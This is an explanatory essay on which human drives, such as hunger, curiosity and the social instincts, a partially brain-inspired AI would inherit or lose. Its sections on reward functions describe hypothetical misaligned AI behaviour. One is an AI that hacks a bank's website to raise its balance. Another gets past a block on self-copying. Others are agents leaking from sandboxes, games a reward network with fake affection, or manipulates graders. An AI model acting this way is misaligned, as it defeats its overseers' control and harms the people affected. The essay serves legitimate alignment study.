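# Which humanlike drives a partially brain-inspired AI would inherit or lose

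## Brain-inspired AI, drives, and the ways a drive can be passed on

Brain-inspired AI is artificial intelligence that copies some of the brain's learning methods or structure but does not copy any particular person's brain. Some authors call it "neuromorphic AI" or "brain-like AGI". AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can figure things out and get things done across the same range as people. Humans have drives, which are inborn sources of motivation, such as hunger, curiosity or the wish to be liked, that make some things rewarding or unpleasant in themselves. An engineer who copies part of the brain might copy the mechanism behind a drive, leave it out, or copy it in a form that works differently in its new setting. Researchers disagree about what would happen to each drive, and the outcome would affect how such AIs treat people and one another.

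### Between a full copy and a fresh design

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three routes to human-level AI. To emulate a particular person, engineers scan that person's brain, turn the scan into a model and run it on a computer. In a second approach, programmers devise the algorithms of intelligence themselves, without basing them on the brain. Brain-inspired AI lies between the two, since its builders study the brain and copy certain key features. Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain, rather than a particular person's, somewhere between brain-inspired AI and emulation.

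*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. It calls a model that matches the outputs by other means a simulation, and gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. Likewise, a faithful emulation of an ambitious person would be ambitious from the same inner causes as the original. It would keep every drive that person had, including the ones nobody would choose to copy, whereas an AI designed from scratch would not need to have any of them.

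Which features of the human brain a brain-inspired AI keeps depends on its builders. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (revised 2024), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, defines brain-like AI as AI that uses similar algorithmic ingredients to the brain's and is intelligent "for the same underlying reasons". Engineers may take those ingredients from neuroscience or reinvent them, and they need not simulate neurons. Byrnes expects builders to omit whatever they can to make their job easier, and medical cases suggest that they can omit a lot. Some highly intelligent people have no sense of smell, some have been quadriplegic from birth, and some people born without a cerebellum hold down jobs and live independently. Byrnes concludes that a brain-like AI's motivations could well be "radically nonhuman".

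Partial copying is also the approach that attracts money now. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and no method has yet recorded single spikes from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once. In June 2026, the startup Flourish raised $500 million to develop brain-inspired models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The company is aiming for lower energy use and continuous learning, not human motives.

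DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing program is a precedent for this kind of borrowing. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes it as partly an echo of the replay of past experience in the hippocampus and of learning driven by the chemical messenger dopamine. The program used these methods to pursue game points, which no animal pursues by instinct.

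### Reward, drives and learned goals

Reinforcement learning, the technique behind that program, is learning by trial and error from a score. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, lays out the standard scheme. At each step the learner, or agent, registers the state of its surroundings and acts. The surroundings change, and a component that Barto calls the critic sends back a number, the reward signal. The reward function is the rule by which the critic turns events into numbers. The agent gradually adjusts its way of choosing actions so as to raise the total reward it can expect in future, usually with later rewards counting for less:

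r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step is worth 8.1 now, so an agent that has learned to expect it will accept a loss of 1 at the first step to get it.

Barto places the critic inside the animal, as part of its nervous system, rather than treating it as a trainer who hands out treats. Food is an object in the world, and circuits in the brain produce the reward signal when the animal eats. In these terms, a drive is an inborn part of the reward function.

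Reinforcement learning theory takes the reward function as given. The designer can supply any bounded rule that assigns numbers to states, and the learning procedure stays the same. We can therefore conceive of a mind with human powers of learning and quite different drives. Barto cautions that reward signals are only one component of motivation in real animals, so the scheme may leave out things that matter.

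Hunger is a drive, whereas getting out of debt is a learned goal. People are not born with a concept of debt or a brain circuit that responds to it. They learn over years that money brings food, safety and other people's respect, and that debt threatens all of these. Psychologists use the term "secondary reinforcer" for something that has become rewarding through repeated pairing with an inborn reward. Barto describes an artificial counterpart in which the agent learns to predict future reward, and a rise in the prediction then works as a reward itself.

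A learned goal therefore depends on both a drive and a history. An AI with a perfect copy of the human wish for approval, but no experience of wages, rent or creditors, would have no reason to dread debt. It could share the human drive and still learn goals that no human has.

### Two subsystems in the brain

To locate the reward function in the brain, Byrnes's *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026) first divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch during the individual's lifetime and parts that don't. A part that learns from scratch initially produces signals no more useful than chance, like an artificial neural network with random settings, and becomes useful with experience.

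Byrnes calls the parts that pass this test the Learning Subsystem. It contains the whole cortex, broadly defined to include the hippocampus and part of the amygdala; the striatum, a group of structures beneath the cortex; and the cerebellum. Cortex and striatum together make up about 80% of the human brain's volume, and the cerebellum about 10%. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, which Byrnes puts at under 10%. It consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, along with a few small structures such as the habenula. The genome specifies its circuits, which work from birth. Some control behaviour directly. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to one that makes the mouse run. Others send the Learning Subsystem its reward signals, and these supply the drives.

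Both halves have some inborn features and some capacity to change with experience. On this account, the cortex starts with learning rules, a large-scale wiring plan and settings such as learning rates, but no content. The hypothalamus also changes with experience. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive if it keeps winning fights. Byrnes compares this to a counter that tallies victories, which is far simpler than a system that can learn chess or French.

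Byrnes's division resembles the "triune brain," a model that Paul MacLean proposed in the 1960s and neuroscientists have since discarded. MacLean held that evolution added three layers one after another: a reptilian core, a limbic system for emotion, and a rational neocortex on top. This history is wrong because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three. Byrnes divides the brain by how each part comes to work and doesn't claim that either half is newer. He also assigns the striatum and hippocampus to the learning side, whereas MacLean grouped the striatum with the reptilian core and the hippocampus with the hypothalamus.

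Versions of the two-part picture are widespread. Marblestone finds that it overlaps substantially with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's proposed design for general intelligence and with Max Bennett's book *A Brief History of Intelligence*. He also cites a 2023 survey of the mouse brain, in which Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is roughly what one would expect if the genome's detailed instructions about behaviour are concentrated there. The evidence is suggestive, and Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

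Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker argue, against Byrnes, that the cortex contains inborn specialised modules. If they are right, an AI that copies the cortex might inherit some human drives, whereas on Byrnes's view engineers could reproduce the workings of nine tenths of the brain without passing on any. Flourish plans to study cortical columns, small repeating structures in the cortex, so its work concerns the part of the brain that Byrnes assigns to learning.

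### Three routes for a drive

The most obvious way to give an AI a humanlike drive is to copy it. Someone would work out what the brain circuit behind the drive does and write an equivalent into the AI's reward function. That equivalent would also need inputs that signal the same things as they do in the body. Researchers disagree about how hard this would be for the social instincts, the inborn reactions that underlie compassion, pride, guilt and loyalty.

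An AI can also learn a drive from people, by growing up among them or by training on what they have written. The diary model is a small example. This can happen even when an AI's design has little to do with neuroscience, as with today's language models, because their training text comes from people who get hungry, fall in love and fear death. Such training certainly passes on patterns of behaviour, but a model's fluent talk is not enough to tell whether the training also passes on anything that works like the original drive.

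Finally, an AI could develop a drive because the drive is useful. Very different goals can require some of the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, a tendency that AI researchers call instrumental convergence. Competition can have a similar effect without anyone planning it. Eth, drawing on the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, describes a market in which firms run many copies of whichever emulations earn the most. The population of emulations would become more work-oriented, even if nobody edited their minds.

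In an experiment by Mollenauer that Barto recounts, rats learned to run down an alley for food, and those trained hungry ran faster than those trained well fed. A third group was trained hungry and then tested when no longer deprived of food. These rats slowed down immediately, before they could have learned that the food was now less rewarding. So hunger includes an internal state that acts directly on behaviour, as well as a learned estimate that food is good.

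If engineers build an AI from the brain's learning methods alone, hunger is lost. If they also copy the hypothalamic circuits, they must connect them to something. Byrnes points out that programmers could write virtual hormones, and with a virtual body as well, hunger might be kept more or less whole. If they connect the circuits to a battery gauge instead, hunger is distorted into an appetite for charge.

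A language model trained on many descriptions of hunger can write about it convincingly, and might even describe itself as hungry. But it lacks the drive itself, because it has no blood sugar and no internal state corresponding to the one that slowed the rats.

An AI with no hunger in its design may still pursue electricity and chips as persistently as a starving animal pursues food, because it needs them to finish a long task. The animal stops when it is full, but the AI would stop only when more resources no longer helped with its task, and for some tasks that point may never come. This matters when two AIs share a power supply, because an AI whose appetite can be satisfied would leave some power for the other.

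### The worry about partial copies

Writers on AI risk have long regarded partially brain-inspired AI as worse than either a full brain emulation or a design built from first principles. According to the entry on neuromorphic AI at LessWrong, a discussion site, a partial copy doesn't replicate human values as closely as an emulation would, and it lacks the theoretical guarantees that a cleaner design might allow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the second point in an article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014). He argued that working from first principles would force programmers to understand what they were building, whereas borrowing from biology is like passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers.

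Eth draws this worry as a curve of expected safety against likeness to the human brain. As an AI becomes more brainlike, it becomes messier and so harder to align with any values its makers might choose. But an AI close to full likeness would have human values such as compassion built in. Together, these effects make the curve J-shaped, with its lowest point at brain-inspired AI and its highest at emulation. The curve illustrates an argument and is not based on measurements.

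Bostrom doubted that researchers could go straight to emulations good enough to preserve a whole personality. He expected cruder versions to come first and yield a "distorted human-ish mind", and he expected the research to lead to neuromorphic AI even earlier. The state of the field gives this some support. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models still largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole circuits work, and that most wiring maps carry little information about molecules. If drives depend on many special cell types and their chemistry, as the mouse survey hints, a crude scan could damage them while leaving much of the learning machinery usable.

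Two assumptions behind the worry look weaker now than when Bostrom and Eth wrote. The first is that an AI designed from scratch would have a clean design. Today's leading systems are large neural networks that get their abilities from training, and nobody can prove the kind of theorems about their behavior that Bostrom hoped for. The second is that similarity to the brain is a single quantity. Under Byrnes's division, one design could match the cortex closely and have no human drives, while another could combine a learning method unlike the brain's with a careful copy of the circuits behind compassion. The two would be close together on Eth's axis but behave very differently.

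No one has yet built an emulation of a human, or an AI with a working copy of the human Steering Subsystem. The evidence comes from animals, people with unusual brains, and machines that only partly resemble the brain, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement about where drives come from.

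## The view that a copied cortex would have no drives of its own

Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the brain research company Numenta, argues in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that a brain-inspired AI need not inherit any human drives. Its builders could copy only the neocortex, the folded sheet that makes up most of the human cortex, and leave out the older parts of the brain. Byrnes, who credits Hawkins as an influence, divides the brain in much the same way. But Hawkins doesn't believe that intelligent machines will turn on people of their own accord, whereas Byrnes considers human extinction likely on the present course.

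### Hawkins's map

Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. In a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Jeff Hawkins*), he says the neocortex makes up about three quarters of the brain and contains some 150,000 columns. On his theory, every column learns its own models of objects, and the columns determine what a person perceives through something like a vote. For example, someone who picks up a new water bottle expects the cap to turn a certain way, and corrects their model if it turns the other way.

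The circuitry repeats across the whole cortex, so Hawkins infers that every column runs the same learning procedure. He therefore doesn't look for special circuits for understanding people, because the columns would model people and what they want the same way they model everything else. He points out that he could study apes and learn about their culture without being an ape.

Motives come from what he calls the old brain. In the book he imagines a hungry person deciding where to look for food. The neocortex recalls two places that had food in the past, one reached along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. Nothing in the neocortex's model makes either route better. But the older areas associate tigers with danger and release the stress hormone cortisol and other chemicals that deter the person from crossing the field.

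In Hawkins's view, a copy of only the neocortex would have the knowledge of the river and the tigers without the hunger or the fear. He compares it to a map, which people can use for good or ill but which "has no motivations on its own". He told Fridman that it would not even care about survival, because a copied neocortex is not going to conclude, "I understand the world. Therefore, I care to live."

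Hawkins says that this confidence comes from knowing the mechanism, just as a computer's designer knows that no software can make the computer add a register, a small internal storage slot, to itself. He does fear machines that copy themselves, because copying makes evolution possible, and he urges people never to build one. The register comparison works for the learning procedure, which stays as the engineers made it, but it works less well for a machine's goals once someone connects a reward signal, because those goals also depend on what the machine learns. Hawkins concedes that computer designers similarly can't predict what people will run on their machines, including viruses.

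A brain researcher who reviewed *A Thousand Brains* for The Humanist also raises an anatomical objection. The cortex and the old brain are so densely interconnected that the reviewer finds it hard to see how they could work separately, and compares the cortex to a graphics processor, which speeds up many tasks but can't run without the central processor. Byrnes's division answers part of this objection, because engineers could copy the rest of his Learning Subsystem too and still leave out the drives. But if the cortex also needs signals from the brainstem to learn, a copy of the cortex alone would model the world poorly.

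### No ancestors that struggled to survive

Hawkins's argument depends on which parts of the brain engineers copy, but an argument from evolution reaches a similar conclusion for AI of any design. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors. Intelligence helped those ancestors gain rank and have offspring. But intelligence is only a means of reaching goals. Natural selection supplied the goals as instincts, which even the simplest organisms have. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

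Zador and LeCun support this view with examples of intelligent animals whose social lives differ from ours. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females don't seek dominance at all. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. The elephants are good evidence for this, since the two sexes presumably have similar intelligence but only the males fight. However, the comparison has no bearing on whether a machine might seek power as a step towards some other goal, which would not require an instinct.

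The engineer Eric Drexler makes the argument more general. He objects to "unconditional anthropomorphism", the unexamined assumption that any sufficiently capable problem-solving system will resemble an animal. An animal has one viewpoint and carries out one sequence of actions, and it exists because its ancestors survived long enough to reproduce. None of this has to be true of an AI system. Drexler adds that even the rational agent, the abstract decision-maker used in much theoretical work, began as an idealised human. He accepts that AI systems could be like us. His argument therefore undercuts the claim that they must have a survival instinct, but it doesn't show that the ones people build will lack one.

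Arguments from ancestry apply to an AI's design, but not to the human writing that language models learn from. LeCun draws this distinction himself. In a reply to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he calls language models "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans who produced the text". Hawkins could reply, using his example of apes, that knowing how an ape behaves is different from behaving like one. That answer works for a system that only builds models, but it is weaker for one trained to produce whatever a person would say next, because it uses its knowledge of people to act like them.

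### The reward function that builders attach

In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes finds each step of Hawkins's argument reasonable on its own, but objects that "a cortex by itself was never the plan." He argues that a cortex without motivation would do nothing useful, so builders will attach some kind of Steering Subsystem, and the machine's safety will depend on what that subsystem rewards. Builders can include human drives, the few signals a learner may need to get started, and rewards that no animal has ever had.

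Byrnes gives the example of a machine learning researcher building an AI to make money, who would almost certainly write a reward function based on a bank balance. Byrnes expects this to work well for a while. Once the AI became competent enough, it would find strategies the researcher never intended, such as borrowing money or hacking the bank's website, even though it had no human wish for luxury or rank. Two rival firms could take identical copies of the same neocortex, reward each copy for its own firm's balance, and end up with machines in conflict.

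Hawkins agrees that machines need goals. He writes in the book that nobody would want to send robot construction workers to Mars and find them "lying around in the sunlight all day". He also told Fridman that an intelligent system needs goals and safeguards as well as a neocortex. But he treats both as ordinary engineering. His car, for example, follows his directions but brakes when it detects that he is about to hit something, because engineers programmed it to.

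The dispute is about how hard it is to write the goals. Byrnes starts from Hawkins's tiger example, in which older brain areas judge the neocortex's route across the field. An AI would likewise need a component to judge the plans its neocortex produces. If this component understands the world as well as the neocortex does, it needs motives of its own, and the builders face the same problem again. If it is a simple program, it can't understand the plans. A robot building a Mars colony may need an oxygen machine, which needs a gear, which needs a lubricant, and a simple program has no concept of a lubricant. The program would have to learn to approve patterns of activity in the neocortex that tend to lead towards the colony, without understanding what they mean.

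This can go wrong in two ways. The rule for the final goal may be a poor stand-in for what the builders want, as with the bank balance, and the approvals the judge learns along the way may drift from the rule. A neural network trained to recognise patterns could serve as the judge without needing motives of its own. Byrnes accepts that possibility but doesn't know what examples to train it on.

The car's brakes are a weak precedent for safeguards because a car doesn't try to get around them. To enforce Hawkins's own ban on self-copying, engineers could add a program that blocks any attempt to copy the machine's code. But a machine that could reach its goal more easily with extra copies would have a reason to get past the block, and it would be far more intelligent than the program enforcing it. Byrnes would still install the block, especially for early training, but he wouldn't expect it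 to hold later unless the machine was also motivated to keep it.

### LeCun's built-in objectives

In 2019 LeCun stressed the instincts that AI lacks, but he now also proposes to build some in. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton urged researchers to give AI nurturing instincts, LeCun responded in August 2025 that this was a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", in which a system can only take actions that serve the objectives people give it, within strict guardrails. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, the guardrails would include subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as one that stops a robot from swinging its arm near people, especially while it holds a kitchen knife. LeCun regards such hard-coded goals as the AI equivalent of animal and human drives.

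This brings LeCun close to Byrnes's premise. In his reply to Bengio, he said, "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective." Such an AI would be safe because its builders had chosen the right drives, not because it had none. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun expects these systems to be safe by construction and compares the risk to that of flying. But a guardrail can protect only what the system detects. The kitchen-knife rule requires the robot to recognise knives and people. Empathy requires much more, since the system must work out what someone feels and give that feeling weight in its decisions.

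LeCun has since left Meta to build "world models" at his startup AMI Labs, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. These models are meant to give an AI an understanding of its surroundings, much like Hawkins's map. In October 2026 he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He also blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaks in the sandboxes meant to contain them, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. A leak can explain how an agent reached the outside world, but explaining what it did there requires looking at what its training had led it to pursue, even if that included no wish to dominate anyone.

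### The "we" that resists the old brain

Byrnes also replies that Hawkins's book is inconsistent. In chapter 10, Hawkins writes that the neocortex's model of the world "by itself has no goals or values". In chapter 16, he describes "we", meaning the model of ourselves in the neocortex, as trapped in a body largely controlled by "an ignorant brute, the old brain". He warns that the old brain could ruin the better future we can imagine. Byrnes points out that a model with no goals or values wouldn't aspire to a better future or plot against the brainstem.

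Byrnes suspects that Hawkins is sorting motives by how people feel about them, assigning the ones they are proud of, such as wanting to understand the universe, to the neocortex, and hunger and lust to the old brain. On Byrnes's account, all these motives ultimately come from the Steering Subsystem. Inner conflict arises because a plan can be more or less appealing depending on how a person thinks about it. Someone who doesn't want to go to the gym might still like the idea of going to the gym and being healthy. The neocortex produced that second description, so the motive seems to come from there, even though the Steering Subsystem made it appealing. Similarly, people who turn down sweets because they don't want to be the sort of person who eats them may be acting on social instincts.

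Hawkins might reply that people learn a model of their own character, as they learn models of their friends, and that this self-image guides what they do. That could explain why resisting the old brain feels like being oneself, but it would not explain why people mind falling short of their self-image.

If Byrnes is right, a copied neocortex would lack admirable motives as well as troublesome ones. Hawkins told Fridman that for him the point of life is to acquire knowledge, and he would like intelligent machines to preserve and extend human knowledge if humanity dies out. A machine that resembled a map would have no drive to do this, just as it would have no drive to eat, so someone would have to give it the goal.

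### A tool that models but does not act

Hawkins's best answer is to leave the goals out and have people question the machine, read its answers and decide what to do. Weather models are already useful in this way, although they have no goals. A copied neocortex might be similarly useful in medicine or engineering. Many such machines could run on one power supply without competing for it, because none of them would be trying to get anything.

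Hawkins's own theory of learning makes a copied cortex without drives harder to build than it sounds. He holds that the brain builds its models through movement. To learn a new house, a person has to walk from room to room and open doors, and something must determine which door to open next. A learner exploring a forest could spend all its time on insects or on how light scatters. People could direct it or give it recordings, but then it would learn only from what they had thought to show it. To explore by itself, it needs some signal that makes one observation more worth having than another.

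Choosing what to think about next raises the same problem. Byrnes was once enthusiastic about tools of this kind but came to doubt that they could be very capable. A system that learns only to predict can give an immediate answer. Harder problems require breaking the question into parts and abandoning dead ends, and he thinks a mind needs rewards to learn these habits. AI developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason through hard problems, which supports his view. Still, a reward for correct answers is much narrower than a reward for a growing bank balance. Hawkins could accept the narrower reward and still have something close to a tool, as long as the training didn't also teach the machine to manipulate whoever marks the answers.

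Byrnes also expects that people won't be satisfied with a tool, because they want robots that do the work. Hawkins, for example, imagines thousands of machine workers preparing Mars for human settlers. Drexler argues that researchers have neglected ways of organising intelligence other than as a single animal-like agent. A Mars project could, for instance, divide planning, checking and construction among separate systems and have people approve each plan. But every developer would have to give up the convenience of handing the whole job to one machine. Byrnes doubts they could all agree to this without solid proof that handing over the whole job ends in catastrophe.

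## The view that curiosity carries over and social instincts are lost

Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that engineers could copy the cortex without copying any drives, and he forecasts which drives they would add. He expects a brain-inspired AI to have something like human curiosity, to lack human social instincts, and to have new drives that no animal has had. He claims that scientists will find it hard to work out how the social instincts operate, and that AI developers have little reason to try.

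### What builders would include

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a Steering Subsystem into three categories. The first is whatever a learner needs to become generally intelligent. His main candidate is curiosity, which would give a learner the reason to explore that a bare cortex lacks. Curiosity alone might not be enough, because a machine that enjoyed finding patterns could study the shapes of clouds forever and ignore people and technology. Byrnes therefore adds a drive to attend to particular things, such as human language. Human newborns seem to have such a drive, in the form of a brainstem mechanism that draws their attention to faces and speech. The first category also includes signals that help organise the Learning Subsystem, such as those that deliver rewards to only some of its parts.

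Byrnes says he doesn't know exactly what belongs on this list, but he expects future AGIs to have whatever does, because a system without it would not become an AGI. He also thinks builders could supply it fairly easily. Machine learning researchers have studied artificial curiosity for years, and a program that recognises human speech is easy to make with today's tools.

Byrnes's second category covers everything else in the human Steering Subsystem, including the social instincts, disgust, awe, the sense of beauty, hunger, pain and the fear of spiders. He predicts that AIs will lack these by default, and would have them only if researchers found out exactly how they work and then persuaded developers to put them in.

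An AI without social instincts could understand ethics well enough to pass an exam in it and still lack the motivation to act ethically. Byrnes compares this to being told that you ought to put pebbles in your ears. You would ask why, and the answer that your ears have no pebbles in them wouldn't move you. Someone can respond the same way to a request to be fair. Reasons must eventually appeal to something the listener finds motivating in itself, and Byrnes holds that in humans the social instincts provide it.

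The last category contains drives that humans don't have, such as drives to raise a bank balance, invent a better solar cell, or do whatever a supervisor wants. Byrnes expects programmers to invent such drives routinely, although nobody knows how to write the supervisor drive.

If he is right, two such AIs sharing a laboratory would explore it eagerly. Neither would feel guilty about breaking an agreement, and each would keep one only while that served its goals, for instance by winning allies. But they also wouldn't resent a broken agreement or enjoy each other's setbacks, because an AI without the human social instincts lacks spite as well as compassion.

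Curiosity and the social instincts are less distinct than the forecast implies. A drive to attend to faces and voices is arguably already social. If an AI needs such a drive to learn language, it would inherit a small part of the human social instincts along with curiosity.

### One repeated design and many special-purpose circuits

Byrnes shares Hawkins's view that the whole cortex runs much the same learning algorithm, so a researcher who thoroughly understood one patch would be well on the way to understanding all of it. Anatomists distinguish about 180 areas in the human cortex, which differ in wiring and in the thickness of their layers. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* treats these differences as adjustments to that algorithm. One reason Byrnes gives is that three-layered cortex shades gradually into six-layered cortex. The intermediate forms would be useless if the two kinds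 ran unrelated algorithms, whereas a single algorithm can work at many settings.

The hypothalamus and brainstem offer no such shortcut. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) compares them to the part of a tax program that spells out individual rules. Even swallowing requires a brainstem circuit to time the contractions of dozens of muscles. The circuit must also account for breathing, so that food stays out of the airway, and for what is already in the mouth and stomach. Swallowing is one of hundreds of such inborn routines, and an engineer who worked out one would learn little about the next.

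Their evidence comes from Chen's 2023 survey of the mouse brain and several similar atlases from the same year. The teams measured gene activity in individual cells, grouped similar cells into types, and found thousands of types. The steering regions have more of this variety than the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, even though they have fewer neurons. Those other four regions mostly reuse the same types with modest local variations. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be especially varied, and in 2004 Richard Masland, who studied the retina, estimated that it might contain as many as 1,000 types.

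Chen and Macosko describe the contrast with a power law. If a region has N neurons and T types of neuron, then

T ≈ cNᵏ

where c is a constant. The exponent k is below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the exponents were 0.2 and 1.2. A learning region with ten times as many neurons as another would then have about 1.6 times as many types, while a steering region with ten times as many neurons would have about 16 times as many.

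This would explain how the cortex of human ancestors could double in size, compared with that of chimpanzees, in only 6 million years. Evolution mostly made more copies of existing parts. Engineers could enlarge an artificial cortex in the same way, but enlarging a circuit for thirst would not produce a sense of loyalty.

Byrnes influenced this interpretation of the atlases, though not the atlases themselves. Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the two-subsystem idea and thank him for help with the writing. The number of cell types is also a poor measure of how hard the social instincts would be to copy. Many types serve breathing, body temperature and other functions that an AI does not need, and nobody knows how many of the thousands take part in social behaviour. In *Two paths forward* (2022, since revised), Byrnes hopes that understanding a fifth of the circuitry might be enough,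 if that fifth accounts for four fifths of human social intuitions and behaviour.

### The symbol grounding problem

Even a complete list of the parts would not explain how an inborn circuit can react to something a person has learned. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad coined the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how abstract symbols come to refer to things in the world. In Byrnes's version, the symbols are concepts the cortex has learned, and fixed circuits must respond to the right ones even though none of them are labeled.

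Suppose a friend tells Hana that Leo, a colleague, finds her attractive. She is delighted before she thinks about any practical consequences. On Byrnes's account, her delight comes from a reward circuit in her hypothalamus or brainstem. But her cortex represents the news as a pattern of activity in neurons that stand for Leo, herself and attraction. She learned these concepts during her life, so her genome could not have determined in advance which neurons would hold them. It therefore cannot simply wire those neurons to the reward circuit.

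The Steering Subsystem has its own senses, which can register a face and the sound of a voice, but they don't help much here. They would have registered almost the same thing if the friend had said that Leo finds Mina attractive, even though Hana might then have felt crushed. Saying that she learned the connection isn't enough either, because learning requires a signal that corrects mistakes. Some inborn circuit would have to detect, at least occasionally, that somebody really was attracted to her.

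Imprinting in geese may solve an easier version of this problem. Goslings follow whatever conspicuous object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, which is nearly always their mother but can be a boot or a box. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025) suggests how this could work. A crude inborn detector responds to anything roughly mother-like, and during those three hours its signal trains a second circuit to recognise the particular object in view. The training then stops permanently. The genome would need to specify only the detector, the timetable and the connection from the second circuit to the Steering Subsystem, without describing the mother.

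For people, Byrnes proposes a large set of trainable circuits called Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one Steering Subsystem reaction from what the cortex is doing. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that there may be hundreds to thousands of them. Over the years, some of Hana's would have learned which of her thoughts come with pleasant feelings. Byrnes suggests that when she imagines Leo's pleasure at seeing her, the same assessors respond faintly, as though the pleasure were her own. An inborn circuit could treat this response as a cue for reward if it also had evidence that she was thinking about another person. Byrnes has also proposed a related circuit for compassion.

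All of this is conjecture, and Byrnes presents it that way. His *Neuroscience of human sexual attraction triggers* (2025) offers two hypotheses about the related question of how somebody's appearance triggers attraction. One relies on visual cues that the brainstem detects, and the other on a faint simulation of another person's bodily feelings.

Engineers would have options that evolution lacked. They could train a separate network on labelled examples of people expressing liking, and use its scores in the AI's reward function. They could also search inside the trained AI for the concept they wanted. Byrnes doubts that such a search could keep up, because a brain-like AI would have millions of unlabelled concepts and would keep changing them as it learned. The separate network looks more practical, although it might respond to the wrong thing, as a gosling can imprint on a boot. The AI could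 then earn reward by finding messages that the network scored as affectionate when nobody felt any affection. Engineers might still manage a rough equivalent of the wish to be liked well before anyone understands the human version.

### Whether the cortex starts without content

The symbol grounding problem is this severe only if the cortex learns its concepts from scratch. Zador, who wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator* with LeCun, argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that most animal abilities come from wiring specified by the genome, and that AI researchers overestimate the role of learning. Byrnes objects that Zador discusses the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex might differ sharply from the brainstem. He says the brainstem can account for inborn behaviour, such as mice fleeing from birds.

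Research on infants is a more direct challenge. Developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke believe that children start with "core knowledge" of objects, numbers and other people. For example, infants a few months old look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another, as if they had expected it to stop.

Byrnes first asks whether any such result is sound. Some researchers reported that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, but newborns also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. He then asks whether the infant could have learned the ability, since a three-month-old has already been awake for about 4 million seconds. Lastly, he asks which part of the brain is responsible. According to a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and researchers have often attributed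 to the cortex what the brainstem does.

These are reasonable questions, but they make the hypothesis hard to refute. Byrnes can attribute abilities that appear late to learning and those that appear early to the brainstem. Only an experiment that controlled both the infant's experience and the brain region involved could settle the matter, and this is rarely possible with human babies.

His anatomical evidence is easier to assess. The human cerebellum contains about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. The genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so it probably doesn't specify every connection. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of similar cells. If the details of the mixing are random, the circuits that receive the mixed signals must learn before they can use them. This argument is strong for the cerebellum.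 Many areas of the cortex have similar cells in their input layer, but the evidence doesn't rule out inborn preferences elsewhere in the cortex.

Byrnes admits that the symbol grounding problem could count against his claim that the cortex learns from scratch. If no circuit could connect inborn reactions to unlabelled concepts, people's social instincts would show that the claim is wrong. He thinks a solution exists, but he has not yet demonstrated one in a brain.

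Even if Zador or Spelke is right, brain-inspired AIs would not inherit social instincts automatically. If engineers copied the cortex's learning rules but started from random connections, their system would lack whatever knowledge evolution had stored in the connections, so they would have to copy the inborn wiring too. However, if the cortex has an inborn place for the concept of another person, the reward circuits have something fixed to connect to, and researchers would have a much simpler mechanism to find.

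### Social circuits in the hypothalamus

Byrnes expects to find compact circuits behind the social instincts, similar to the one behind hunger. One population of neurons in the hypothalamus seems to respond to undernourishment by producing the sensation of hunger and making food rewarding. It also reduces fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. If similar circuits exist for the social instincts, a researcher could copy one of them without decoding the rest of the hypothalamus.

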